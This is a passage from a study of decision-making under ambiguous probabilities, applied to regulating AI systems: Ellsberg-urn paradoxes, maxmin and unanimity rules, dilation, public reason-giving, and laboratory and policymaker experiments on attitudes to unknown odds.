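| Bet on red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Bet on black | $66.67 | $0 |

Before the draw, the player plans to bet on black, because 60 of the 90 balls are sure to be black or yellow. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the player updates the odds for each possible mixture. If the urn has no yellow balls, the chance of red is one third, and if it has no black balls, red is certain. Black may have no chance, so the player switches to red and ends up with the "red or yellow" bet they had ranked lower.

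A player who doesn't foresee the switch can lose money whichever ball is drawn. Suppose they can have "red or yellow" for free, or pay $1 to enter the game with the announcement. They pay, intending to bet on black, and then switch to red. They have now paid $1 for "red or yellow", which they could have had for free.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, agrees that this player is irrational but blames the lack of foresight. He argues that a theorist can't have all three of these desirable things: the freedom to describe any attitude to ambiguity, dynamic consistency (carrying out the plan one judged best beforehand), and consequentialism (choosing only on the basis of what can still happen). The last two together amount to the sure-thing principle with the usual rule for updating, so people who break that principle have to relax one or the other.

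### Paying not to know

Sophisticated planning gives up dynamic consistency. The player predicts what they will want later and picks the best plan among those they will carry out. This protects them from the $1 loss, but it can make them avoid free information. Suppose they can either bet before the announcement or wait for it. If they bet at once, they can choose "black or yellow", which has a worst-case value of $66.67. If they wait, they know they will switch to red and end up with $33.33. They would therefore pay up to $33.33 to avoid hearing the announcement. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who refused to look at free data should be embarrassed, and they find it odd that people who complain of too little information would turn some down.

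Siniscalchi replies that a player who bets at once instead of waiting gives up information but gains the ability to commit to a plan. Information alone never makes such a player worse off, because anyone who could commit to a plan could always plan to ignore the news. In his variation, players who bet at once can choose only "red or yellow" or black alone, while players who wait can also bet on yellow when they hear that the ball is yellow. A player who could commit would gain from waiting, since they could use the news to build the "black or yellow" bet. A player who can't commit will end up with "red or yellow" either way, so the news neither helps nor harms them.

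The dispute is then about whether it's reasonable to want to limit one's own later choices. Smokers do this when they throw away their cigarettes, because they can't reason away the craving. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people can, however, change how they think about uncertainty once they see where it leads. Siniscalchi answers that if people have reflected on their preferences and kept them, theorists who object are only expressing their own tastes.

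This defence makes sophisticated planning coherent, but a regulator who expected to react badly to a partial audit would still have a reason not to commission one. Public bodies can commit to a plan more easily than individuals can, for instance by publishing in advance what they will do after each possible result. But when the result arrives, they may have to defend an action that no longer seems best to them.

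### Keeping to the plan

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff preserve dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. After hearing "not yellow", their player drops the mixtures that would overturn the plan to bet on black, which are those with fewer than 15 black balls. The worst-case chance of black is then 15/45, or one third, the same as for red, so the player has no reason to switch.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the player's beliefs depend on money already spent. Suppose that yellow pays only if the player buys an upgrade before the draw. The player buys it at $30, because $66.67 − $30 = $36.67 is better than the $33.33 from a bet on red alone, but not at $40. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the upgrade is useless and both versions of the player face the same bets with the same information. Yet the one who paid bets on black and the one who didn't bets on red, so the choice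 depends on a sunk cost, which first-year economics students learn to ignore.

Siniscalchi calls this example rhetorical, since the approach is meant to let beliefs depend on the original plan. But he has his own misgivings about it. Suppose the urn contains at most 30 black balls. A player who would have won on yellow, and who planned to bet on black, must now drop every mixture except 30 balls of each colour, which leaves them with exact odds. A player who would have won nothing on yellow keeps all the mixtures. Both have heard the same announcement, so the ambiguity they face depends on more than their information, whereas in Ellsberg's definition it depended only on that.

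Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider keep consequentialism and restrict the set of priors so that reversals can't occur. Their condition, rectangularity, requires the set to include every combination of one prior's probability for the news with another prior's probabilities given that news. If the urn has no black balls, the chance of hearing "not yellow" is one third. If it has no yellow balls, the chance of red after "not yellow" is one third. Multiplying the two gives red a probability of one ninth, although everyone knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. The opposite combination makes red certain.

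With all these combinations in the set, "black or yellow" has a worst-case value of $0, while "red or yellow" still has one of $33.33. The player therefore prefers "red or yellow" from the start and never reverses. But they no longer make Ellsberg's choice, and they have to act as if they didn't know how many red balls there were. The condition does no harm when news settles everything, or when it leaves the ambiguity unchanged, as when the experimenter says only whether the ball is red. It does cause trouble with much of the evidence about an AI system, because that evidence resolves only part of the ambiguity.

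Some rules avoid these objections. Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave Bewley's unanimity rule and minimax regret out of their critique. Under the unanimity rule, the player can't rank betting on red against betting on black either before or after the announcement, so there is no ranking to reverse. Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, adds that many of the arguments don't apply to newer models of ambiguity, and that Ellsberg's urns are a poor example of why reasonable people might want to act on them. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, points out that one can also start from the premise that ambiguity aversion is rational and conclude that planning under ambiguity may simply be hard, and that people may have to get used to it.

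### When evidence widens the range

Evidence can also make a known probability ambiguous. Suppose exactly half of a company's AI models have a certain fault. Permitting a model brings 10 units of benefit if it is sound and 6 units of harm if it is faulty. The expected value of permitting a model is therefore ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2, so the regulator permits it. Now the company offers a free test that nobody has validated. The test is equally accurate on sound and faulty models, but its accuracy could be anything from 30% to 70%.

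If the test reports a fault, the chance of a fault equals the test's accuracy, so it goes from exactly 50% to somewhere between 30% and 70%. If the test reports no fault, the chance is one minus the accuracy, which has the same range. In both cases, a maxmin regulator will assume a 70% chance and refuse the model, since 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 6 = −1.2. The regulator knows before the test that it will refuse the model whatever the result, so it would give up as much as 2 units of value to avoid running the test. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect in 1993 under the name dilation.

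Defenders of sets of probabilities reply that the wider range accurately reflects what the regulator knows. Once the report is in, whether the model is faulty depends only on whether the test was right, and the regulator knows little about that. This explains why the range widens, but not why the regulator should act on the wider range when the old figure of 50% came from good data. A regulator who gave accuracies above and below 50% equal weight would still put the chance of a fault at 50% and permit the model.

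The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele suggested in 2016 that the trouble lies partly in the decision rule. They favour theories that permit people to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to. The unanimity rule is permissive in this way. It can't rank permitting the model against refusing it after either test result, so the regulator may still permit the model as planned. Maxmin requires refusal after either result, which gives the regulator a reason to avoid the test.

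### Turning down a certain gain

Some critics argue that ambiguity-averse people will refuse bets that are certain to make money. *Introduction* (Weisbach 2015) gives the example of a weighted coin whose chance of heads is between 40% and 60%. One bet costs $50 and pays $110 on heads, and another costs $50 and pays $110 on tails. At a 40% chance of winning, either bet has an expected value of 0.4 × $110 − $50 = −$6, so a maxmin player offered only one of them refuses. But taking both costs $100 and pays $110 whichever way the coin lands. The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar pair of bets in 2010 to argue that rational people should have exact probabilities.

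The example works only against people who consider each bet in isolation. A maxmin player who is offered both at once accepts them for a sure gain of $10. If the bets come one after the other and the player knows the second is coming, they accept the first because the two together guarantee the gain. A player who doesn't know about the second bet may refuse both, but the first bet alone doesn't offer a certain gain. They may later regret refusing it, as anyone may regret a decision after learning something new.

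This objection is weaker than the one based on the urn that led the player to waste $1. It shows that ambiguity-averse people need to consider their decisions together. Someone with a single probability needs to do so less, because the expected value of several bets is the sum of their individual expected values.

### The case against picking a number

In several articles from 2008 onwards, Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argued that rational beliefs need reasons. Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent, but don't require the beliefs behind them to have any basis. Someone convinced, without evidence, that an AI system would become conscious next week could obey every axiom. They argued that when the evidence doesn't favour one probability over others, it may be more rational to admit this than to choose a figure and act on it, even if admitting it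 means breaking an axiom.

Manski sees the same fault in scientific practice. In 1953, Milton Friedman advised economists to choose among equally well-supported hypotheses by criteria such as simplicity, and admitted that the choice would be partly arbitrary. Manski objects that Friedman never explained why economists should choose only one hypothesis when they could report the predictions of every plausible one. Journals and the public reward strong conclusions, which gives researchers an incentive to choose one. Two researchers can then make confident but contradictory predictions from the same data.

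An obvious reply is that people have to act, and they can act on a number without believing it. If the evidence allows both 0.1% and 2%, a regulator could pick 1%. The choice is arbitrary at worst, and it keeps the regulator's decisions consistent. Nehring answers with a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they have so much to gain if God exists.

In Nehring's version, a secular life is worth −10 if God exists and 0 if not, while a religious life is worth 9 if God exists and −1 if not. The religious life is better if the probability of God is above 5%, so choosing it is defensible if any probability from 0% to 10% seems reasonable. Suppose instead that there are more than 20 faiths, each with a jealous god, and no evidence for one over another. Following the wrong faith is worth −11 if some other god exists. If a believer picks one of *m* faiths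 at random and one of the gods exists, the expected value is 9/*m* − 11(*m* − 1)/*m* = −11 + 20/*m*, which is below the secular life's −10 when *m* is more than 20. If no god exists, the believer gets −1 instead of 0. A random choice of faith is therefore worse than a secular life whether or not one of the gods exists.

Picking a faith on a whim, such as by the colour of the priests' robes, is no better founded than picking at random. The believer would have to act as if one god had a probability of at least 5% and the others less, even though the evidence for each is the same. Nehring concludes that assigning an arbitrary probability can be a mistake.

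Nehring doesn't think this supports ambiguity aversion as such. He thinks the rational response is "robustness", which means choosing what one can endorse across all the reasonable probabilities, given the options available. A robust chooser might adopt a religion if there were only one and live a secular life if there were thirty, which breaks the usual rule that adding options shouldn't change the ranking of the old ones. Nehring shows that people who insist on that rule arrive at a version of maxmin whose set of priors contains exactly the reasonable probabilities. He calls this "semi-rational".

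Al-Najjar and Weinstein question whether people who don't know the odds have anything to be cautious about. If probabilities are only a person's own degrees of belief, as Bruno de Finetti held, then nobody can have the wrong ones. They prefer Émile Borel's definition, in which the true probability is the one that the best-informed people share. Under that definition, it makes sense to worry about not knowing the odds when somebody else knows them better and may take advantage. They suggest that people learn this caution by dealing with used-car sellers and betting at racetracks, then wrongly apply it to experiments with urns that nobody can manipulate. Siniscalchi doubts that this mistake could explain so many experimental results across so many countries.

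An AI regulator is often more like a used-car buyer than someone betting on draws from an urn. A company applying for permission may have seen tests that the regulator hasn't, and it chooses when to apply and what to disclose. Even on the critics' account, this gives the regulator good reason to be wary of a favourable estimate. But on that account, the right remedy would be to obtain the company's information, and the caution should disappear when both sides know equally little.

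### Convincing others

Gilboa, Schmeidler, Maccheroni and Marinacci proposed in 2010 that a choice can be rational in two senses. It is objectively rational if the chooser can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the chooser that it is wrong.

In the example with the two experts, the regulator could convince anyone that the original staged release is better than the badly designed one, because it is better on both experts' figures. The regulator could not convince everyone that release is better than refusal, because an opponent could cite the 2% estimate and the regulator could not disprove it. Nor could anyone prove to a regulator who refused that the refusal was wrong. Objective rationality therefore corresponds to Bewley's unanimity rule and often gives no answer. Subjective rationality can allow more than one answer.

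The paper connects the two with a pair of conditions. People should choose an option whenever they could convince others that it is better. If they can't convince others that an uncertain option is at least as good as a sure one, they should take the sure one. With some more standard axioms, these conditions lead to maxmin, with the same set of priors that the unanimity rule uses. On this account, ambiguity aversion comes from placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to give up certainty.

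A critic could reverse the burden of proof and favor the uncertain option unless somebody could show that the sure one was at least as good. Decisions would then depend only on the best case. The argument also needs a sure option, and the example has one only because refusal is assumed to have a fixed value of 0. Where refusing a system also has uncertain effects, as with AI for drug discovery, neither choice is entitled to the benefit of the doubt.

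### Deciding for the public

Weisbach asks whether people who are averse to ambiguity would want the government to be averse to it on their behalf. Al-Najjar (2015), in *A Bayesian Framework for the Precautionary Principle*, thinks not. He argues that a rational policy process must use ordinary probabilities, because otherwise it could recommend policies that depend on sunk costs or suppress free information. People also hire experts partly to avoid their own mistakes, but this argument assumes that ambiguity aversion is a mistake. Whether it is one depends partly on whether it comes from trouble with compound gambles. In *Ellsberg re-revisited*, Berger and Bosetti (2016) tested that link on students and policymakers.

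Public bodies also act for people who disagree. A private investor can act on a hunch and bear the loss. But if half the public believes the first expert's 0.1% and half believes the second's 2%, a regulator who adopts either figure overrides half the public without giving them a reason they would accept. A regulator who averages the figures treats the dispute as settled, and one who uses maxmin acts on the most worried group's estimate. No rule is neutral between the groups, so the regulator must justify the choice of rule as well as the estimate.

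Even unanimous public support does not always justify a policy. Suppose that under a plan to automate public services, one group would gain 10 units if AI improves quickly and lose 12 if it improves slowly, with the results reversed for another group. Each group is 90% sure that events will go its way, so each expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8 and supports the plan. But in either case one group gains 10 and the other loses 12, for a total of −2. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity". A public body can reject the plan without assigning probabilities to how fast AI will improve, because the total is negative either way.

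The duty to give reasons pushes public bodies towards objective rationality, which may not be enough to decide a case. Weisbach describes an American example that the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule analysed. The US Fish and Wildlife Service had to decide whether the flat-tailed horned lizard was endangered, but scientists had discredited the only method of estimating its numbers, counting droppings. The agency declined to list the lizard, and a court rejected the decision as arbitrary. Vermeule replies that listing it would have been just as arbitrary, and the agency had to do one or the other. He thinks courts should accept an unsupported choice when the law requires a choice and the evidence can't support any.

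Vermeule's argument would protect an AI regulator's decision either to refuse or to allow a release, provided the regulator had honestly looked for evidence. It would not excuse a regulator who invented a precise probability to make the decision look better founded. The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf also would not let technical advisers choose the decision rule. They consider maxmin and minimax regret irrational, and recommend that analysts who can't assign weights to their models show officials the outcomes under all of them.

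Finally, a public body takes many decisions, and these can reduce ambiguity or add to it. Weisbach's pair of coin bets has a counterpart in policy. Suppose one training programme pays off if AI replaces most office work in a region, and another pays off if it doesn't. Each costs $50 million and returns $110 million if it succeeds, and the chance of replacement is between 40% and 60%. A ministry using the maxmin rule would reject both programmes if it assessed them separately, but would see a certain gain of $10 million if it assessed them together. Separate agencies, each applying a cautious rule, could easily miss such gains.

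Approvals of similar AI systems are more likely to depend on the same unknown than to offset one another. Al-Najjar, drawing on work by Yoram Halevy and Vincent Feltkamp, points out that this can justify caution without any ambiguity aversion. Suppose a player bets on red in two draws from the same urn, with the ball put back after the first draw. The chance of losing both bets is 25% with the balanced urn, but about a third with the mystery urn if the player considers every mixture equally likely. Over ten draws, the chance of losing every bet is about 0.1% with the balanced urn and 9.5% with the mystery urn, although the average number of wins is five in both cases. So a regulator who uses a single probability for each approval but is averse to large overall losses still has reason to be careful about approving ten systems that could all fail for the same unknown cause.

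## Laboratory experiments on attitudes to unknown odds

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments based on Ellsberg's urns to measure how many people are averse to ambiguity and how much it changes their choices. The experiments use real draws and usually real money. Most participants prefer an even chance of winning a prize to a chance with unknown odds. When they could lose money, or when winning is unlikely, many don't mind unknown odds or even prefer them.

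### Measuring the attitude

The most direct method is to offer Ellsberg's choice between two urns, for instance using two bags of coloured chips, one with a known mix of colours and one with an unknown mix. Participants pick their own winning colour, so nobody can rig the unknown bag against them. The choice shows whether a participant prefers known or unknown odds but not how strongly, and it misclassifies indifferent people because they still have to pick a bag.

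A matching probability measures the strength of a player's ambiguity aversion. It is the known probability of winning that the player finds exactly as good as the unknown one. Researchers usually find it by offering a list of choices between a bag with an unknown share of winning chips and a bag with 30 winning chips out of 100, then 35, then 40, and so on. A player who switches to the known bag at about 42 winning chips has a matching probability of 42%. Both bets pay the same prize, so risk aversion does not affect the result.

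A player may also give 42% for red because they think the bag is short of red. To rule this out, researchers can ask about black too. If the player also gives 42% for black, the two add up to only 84%, which no belief about the mixture can explain. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*, use this kind of check to avoid assuming anything about what people believe.

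The third measure is a premium in money. Researchers find the sure sum that a player values as much as each bet, and express the difference between the two sums as a share of the average payoff. *The strength of sensitivity to ambiguity* (Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji, 2018) reports that the mean premium was roughly 14% in the studies reviewed in *Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015). The mean premium for avoiding ordinary risk was about 17%. With a prize of €20 and an even chance of winning, a player with both premiums would accept €8.30 instead of the bet at known odds and €6.90 instead of the one at unknown odds.

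Cubitt and colleagues suspect that pessimism about the urn inflated some earlier figures. In their own experiment, a ball drawn from a black bag decided whether the betting bag would hold seven orange balls and three blue or the reverse. Each student looked briefly and privately into the black bag, and so had some idea of the odds but no exact figure. The researchers estimated each student's beliefs, then compared the student with an imaginary person who had the same beliefs and didn't mind ambiguity. The average premium for the 84 students they analysed was about 7%. Just over half the students were averse to ambiguity, about a fifth were neutral and the rest liked it. The estimate relies on the smooth model to separate beliefs from attitudes, a separation that Epstein disputes.

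### Gains and losses, likely and unlikely

Ellsberg's bets offer a reasonable chance of a gain, and he later suggested that the results might differ for other kinds of bets. Studies since then point to a fourfold pattern, in which people tend to avoid ambiguity when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and to seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found the same pattern when people bet on stock indices, whose odds nobody knows exactly.

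An AI catastrophe with a probability of 1% or 2% would be an unlikely loss, so the pattern predicts ambiguity aversion. The evidence for that prediction is weaker than the evidence on likely gains. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, tested 501 people, each on one kind of bet. The bags held up to two colours for the even bets and up to ten for the unlikely ones. Everyone started with €20, which people given loss bets could lose. The researchers first asked for a direct choice and then used a list to find each person's matching probability.

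| Bet | Chose unknown odds | Near neutral on the list | Chose unknown odds, without the near-neutral people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 63% | 15% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 78% | 65% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 70% | 71% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 67% | 28% |

Most people were close to neutral in all four bets. The fourfold pattern appeared only among the rest, who numbered between 17 and 26 for each bet.

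Of the 73 people who faced a 10% chance of losing €20, 46 chose the unknown odds. But 18 of the 25 who weren't near neutral chose the known odds. The median matching probability in this minority was 15%, so a typical member would accept a known 15% chance of the loss to avoid an unknown chance that would be 10% if every colour were equally likely. Of the 48 near-neutral people, 39 chose the unknown odds, so they weren't choosing at random. Some may have had a slight liking for ambiguity that the list couldn't detect because it moved in steps of three percentage points. A vote among all 73 would have favoured the unknown odds, although most people with a clear attitude preferred the known ones.

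Permitting an AI system also brings likely benefits, so a bet that mixes gains and losses is a closer comparison. In one such bet, people had a 90% chance of winning €10 and a 10% chance of losing €10. When people chose directly between known and unknown odds, 58% took the unknown odds, but answers on the list pointed on average to mild aversion to them. Kocher and colleagues generally found less consistent results for mixed bets than for the others.

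They later published the study under a milder title, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2017). Its broad findings match those of the largest international comparison, *Off the charts* (2018). L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found ambiguity aversion for gains in every country, but much weaker aversion for losses. An economist who estimates an ambiguity premium from bets on gains and applies it to a possible disaster is therefore likely to overstate how much people dislike the ambiguity.

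### Insensitivity to likelihood

When the odds are unclear, people distinguish less sharply between likely and unlikely events and treat both as closer to fifty-fifty than they are. This tendency, called likelihood insensitivity, may explain the fourfold pattern better than liking or disliking ambiguity does. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, describe it as a matter of understanding, and ambiguity aversion as a matter of taste.

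The next table gives the matching probabilities of three imaginary people for a loss whose probability is uncertain but centres on 10%, 50% or 90%.

| Centre of the range | Neutral | Averse only | Insensitive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 94% | 82% |

The averse person treats every loss as somewhat likelier than its central estimate. The insensitive person treats the unlikely loss as somewhat likelier than its estimate and the likely loss as somewhat less likely, and so seems to dislike ambiguity about the unlikely loss and like it about the likely one. If the table showed gains, the same answers would indicate a liking for ambiguity at 10% and a dislike at 90%. Insensitivity alone can therefore produce the fourfold pattern, but it can't explain why people avoid Ellsberg's mystery urn, because the insensitive person is neutral there.

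Baillon and colleagues separate the two components by fitting a straight line, *c* + *sp*, to a person's matching probabilities, where *p* is the centre of the range. The index of insensitivity is 1 − *s*, which is 0 for the averse person and 0.2 for the insensitive one. For losses, the index of aversion is 2*c* + *s* − 1, which is twice the line's height above 50% at the middle of the scale. This index is 0.08 for the averse person and 0 for the insensitive one.

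Many experiments with students have found insensitivity, and *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker, 2016) reports it in the wider population. Insensitivity matters most for rare events, because adding one percentage point doubles a probability of 1% but hardly changes one of 50%.

Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu ran the experiment that most closely resembles an unlikely catastrophe. A bag held an unknown number of tickets numbered between 1 and 200. Each of 99 students picked six numbers, and the bets were on one to six of these. If all numbers were equally likely, the chance of drawing one of the numbers in a bet would be 0.5% to 3%. About half of the students could win €300. The others received €300 in cash at the start and could lose it.

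If the students had weighed these chances consistently, their matching probabilities for one number and for three others would have added up to their matching probability for all four. For losses, the sum was too high by a median of 0.75 percentage points, a large excess relative to the 2% chance that four numbers would normally have. For gains, the excess was 0.15 points. The students therefore gave rare events too much weight when considering them separately, especially for losses. About a third of the students were consistently close to neutral, and the researchers found no group that ignored rare events.

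They found hardly any ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's sense. If people were ambiguity averse, their matching probabilities for losing on an event and for losing on its opposite should add up to clearly more than 100%. The median sum was 100% in half of the comparisons and 100.1% in the other half.

One explanation is alpha-maxmin with a wide range of probabilities and similar weight on the best and worst cases. Suppose a regulator's best estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 1.05%, but the regulator sees a 2% chance that this estimate is worthless and the true figure could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall chance then lies between 1.03% and 3.03%, and a regulator who gives both ends equal weight acts on 2.03%. In the example with the two experts, refusal is the best choice above 1.64%, so this regulator refuses a system that the best estimate would have allowed. The same regulator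 would be indifferent between Ellsberg's two urns, because the worst case gets no more weight than the best.

Overweighting also makes decisions depend on how people divide up the dangers. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu point out that a seller could exploit this by splitting one insurance contract into several, each of which the buyer would overvalue. An agency could likewise get a larger total if it estimated the chances of an AI-designed pandemic, an attack on the power grid and a loss of control over an AI system separately than if it estimated the chance of catastrophe as a whole.

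Psychologists have found that people tend to give a rare event too little weight when they learn about it from experience instead of from a description. A regulator may overweight the risk of an AI catastrophe after reading vivid accounts of one, but neglect that risk after watching fifty releases go well.

### Five decks of cards

In most experiments based on Ellsberg's urns, players know every mixture that the urn could contain, but outside the laboratory the experts may all be wrong. *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2023) measured how people react to that possibility. In the experiment, 125 students at Bocconi University in Milan chose red or black and won €20 if a card drawn from a deck was that colour. The decks differed only in what the students knew about them.

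| Deck | What the students knew | Average premium compared with the simple deck |
|---|---|---|
| Simple risk | Half the cards are black | – |
| Compound risk | The deck has one of two mixtures, each with a 50% chance | €0.74 |
| Model ambiguity | The deck has one of the same two mixtures, with unknown chances | €1.46 |
| Misspecification | There is at least a 50% chance of one of the two mixtures, but the deck may have another | €1.91 |
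| Unknown mixture | The deck holds red and black cards | €2.30 |

The two mixtures are like the estimates of two experts. With compound risk, the student knows how likely each expert is to be right. With model ambiguity, the student knows only that one of them is right. With misspecification, both may be wrong. The researchers ran these three bets in two versions, one with decks that were all red or all black and one with decks that were 25% or 75% black.

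For each bet, the students made twelve choices between the bet and a sure sum of up to €20. Sealed envelopes, picked before the experiment, determined which choice counted for payment. A colleague who stayed out of the room had prepared the decks, and the students could inspect them afterwards.

Every deck had an average payoff of €10, so students who cared only about averages would have valued them all equally. On average, the students gave up €0.84, or 8.4% of the expected payoff, to have compound risk instead of model ambiguity. They gave up a further 5.3% to avoid misspecification. The researchers put the combined premium at 10.5%. This is less than the sum of the two premiums because the researchers excluded some inconsistent answers, so each comparison covers a slightly different group of students.

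Model ambiguity and compound risk both involve a draw in two stages, so if people disliked ambiguity only because two-stage gambles confuse them, they would have valued the two decks equally. About 31% of the students reacted to unknown odds but not to the two stages, 41% reacted to both, 8% only to the two stages and 20% to neither. Confusion about two-stage gambles therefore explains only part of the aversion.

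The students were also far less cautious than a strict worst-case rule would make them. In the all-red or all-black version of model ambiguity, the worst case is a deck with no winning cards. A maxmin player who ruled out neither kind of deck would therefore value the bet at nothing, but the students on average valued it only €1.18 less than a bet on the simple deck. They valued it another €0.50 less under misspecification, when other mixtures were also possible. Neither maxmin nor the misspecification rule of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues predicts this extra discount, because under both rules the bet is already worth nothing.

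Two further experiments gave similar results. The combined premium was 13.1% among 84 actuaries, who bet for €200, and 11.2% among 740 students online. On average, neither group paid anything to avoid compound risk.

Aydogan and colleagues admit that a deck of cards is a simplified stand-in for scientific models that may be wrong, and they expect misspecification to matter more in real decisions. The students in their experiment knew that every card would be red or black, but a regulator who doubts the available models of an AI system may not know all the possible outcomes.

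### Conflicting experts and vague experts

The regulator in the earlier example heard one expert say 0.1% and another say 2%. Both experts could instead have said that the chance was between 0.1% and 2%. Maxmin gives the same decision either way, but people may react differently. This matters because advice about AI often comes from confident experts who disagree.

Baillon and colleagues asked 61 engineering students in Paris to imagine that they might lose €1,000 and had consulted two experts. They then found the sure loss that each student considered as bad as the gamble.

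| What the experts say | Average sure loss considered equally bad |
|---|---|
| Both say 10% | €146 |
| Both say somewhere from 0% to 20% | €221 |
| One says 0% and the other says 20% | €102 |

The students disliked vague advice, but they treated conflicting estimates of 0% and 20% as better news than an agreed 10%. The researchers suggest that the expert who said 0% sounded certain, so the students gave that estimate more weight than the 20%. If so, the students reacted this way because they thought the loss less likely, not because they liked ambiguity.

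In a second experiment, students in Rotterdam again rated vague advice centred on a 10% chance of loss as worse than a known 10% chance, treating it like a known chance of 16%. This time they treated conflicting advice much like a known 10%, so only the dislike of vagueness was replicated. The students also estimated how likely the loss was. When one expert said 80% and the other 100%, their average estimate was 91%, slightly closer to the figure from the expert who was certain.

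Other studies disagree about how much the difference between conflict and vagueness matters. Michael Smithson (1999) and Laure Cabantous (2007), who studied insurers, both found that people treat the two differently, but Cabantous and several colleagues found no clear difference in 2011.

The Paris result may not apply to the regulator's two experts, because neither 0.1% nor 2% is a claim of certainty. It would be more relevant if a third expert declared a catastrophe impossible. Baillon and colleagues warn that advisers can gain influence by hiding their doubts, and recommend paying them in ways that reward honest estimates. That would be difficult for AI catastrophes, because it could take decades to tell a good estimate of 0.1% from a bad one.

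### Comparative ignorance

Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed in 1995 that people avoid unknown odds largely because they feel ignorant when they compare the bet with one whose odds they know, or compare themselves with someone who knows more. On this view, someone who saw only the bet with unknown odds would have less reason to value it below a bet with known odds.

Because of this idea, Aydogan and colleagues made sure that nobody in the room, including the experimenters, knew more about the decks than the students did. Their online experiment was partly a test of the idea. Each person saw only one of the three two-stage decks and so couldn't compare model ambiguity with compound risk, but the premium hardly changed. The test was incomplete because everyone also valued the simple deck and the deck with an unknown mixture, so they could still compare known odds with unknown ones.

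If Fox and Tversky are right, a regulator's caution about AI would depend on what else it assesses. An agency that assesses AI systems alongside medicines with long safety records may be stricter about AI than one that deals only with AI, even if both have the same evidence. The medicines' records would not justify the difference, because they provide no information about the AI systems. A regulator could also become more cautious when a company plainly knows more about its system than the regulator does, but that caution would be as reasonable as a used-car buyer's wariness of a better-informed seller.

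### From small bets to catastrophes

The rarest events in these experiments had a chance of about 0.5%, and the largest possible loss was €300. Researchers can't ethically take students' own money, so they either give students money to lose, which some may never regard as theirs, or ask about imaginary losses, as Baillon and colleagues did. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu warn against extrapolating from the more common bets on likely events to rare ones, and their own €300 loss is far smaller than the losses in a catastrophe.

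The way researchers pay players may lead experiments to understate ambiguity aversion. Researchers usually pay for one choice picked at random, and players may treat the random pick as a hedge, like Raiffa's coin. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu thought this might be one reason they found so little aversion. Results also vary between tasks. Kocher and colleagues repeated the classic bet on an even chance of winning €20 as part of a list, and 27% of people changed their answer.

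There is little evidence that attitudes measured in urn experiments predict what people do elsewhere. Trautmann and van de Kuilen describe the results on behaviour outside the laboratory as mixed. Someone who values a bet on coloured chips less because the odds are unknown may not be equally cautious about a new medicine or a new AI system.

Even a reliable premium would be hard to apply. In the two-expert example, release is worth 4.04 and staging 3.60 when the experts get equal weight. If the regulator takes 14% off both values, release stays ahead, 3.5 to 3.1. But the value of release is an expected benefit of 19.8 minus an expected harm of 15.8. If the regulator instead raises the expected harm of both options by 14%, staging comes out ahead, 2.7 to 1.8. Most of the bets behind the 14% figure offered only gains, so they can't show which calculation is right.

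## Experiments with policymakers and risk professionals

Most of the people in those experiments were students. Regulators are older, work with uncertain evidence and have to answer for their decisions, and any of this could change how they treat unknown odds. Researchers have offered climate negotiators bets on Ellsberg's urns, actuaries bets on cards, and physicians bets on the course of a new disease. They have also tested elected politicians, though mostly with known odds.

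### Four urns at the Paris climate conference

Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, report an experiment with 80 attendees from 49 countries at COP21, the UN conference where governments negotiated the Paris climate agreement in December 2015. Forty-three were negotiators, including three heads of delegation. Most of the others were researchers or worked for non-governmental organizations. They had access to some of the negotiating rooms but did not speak for a government. Berger and Bosetti refer to all 80 as policymakers.

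In interviews of about 15 minutes, the researchers asked each person to choose between Ellsberg's balanced urn and each of three other urns. People picked their own winning colour and could say they had no preference between the urns. A correct bet paid €50, but only one respondent in 50 would play for real.

| Urn compared with the balanced one | What people knew about it | Preferred the balanced urn | No preference | Preferred the other urn |
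|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip urn | A fair coin decides whether all 100 balls are red or all are black | 24 | 41 | 15 |
| Experts' urn | One expert says all the balls are red, another says all are black | 41 | 23 | 16 |
| Mystery urn | It holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion | 46 | 22 | 12 |

So 57.5% were averse to ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense, 27.5% were neutral and 15% sought it. The researchers gave the same choices to 189 students at Bocconi University, who could win €15, and 70.4% of them were averse. The conference sample of 80 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the true share of averse people at such conferences could be slightly below half. But 46 people in the sample were averse and only 12 sought ambiguity, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

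The experts' urn is the closest to the AI regulator's problem, although real experts are rarely certain of opposite things. The researchers told participants that both experts were the best available and had excellent track records. Half the policymakers preferred the balanced urn, and a fifth preferred the urn that the experts disagreed about. Participants could choose which colour to bet on, so some of that fifth may have trusted one expert more and backed that expert's colour, thinking their odds were better than even. Their choices would make the group seem less troubled by expert disagreement than it was.

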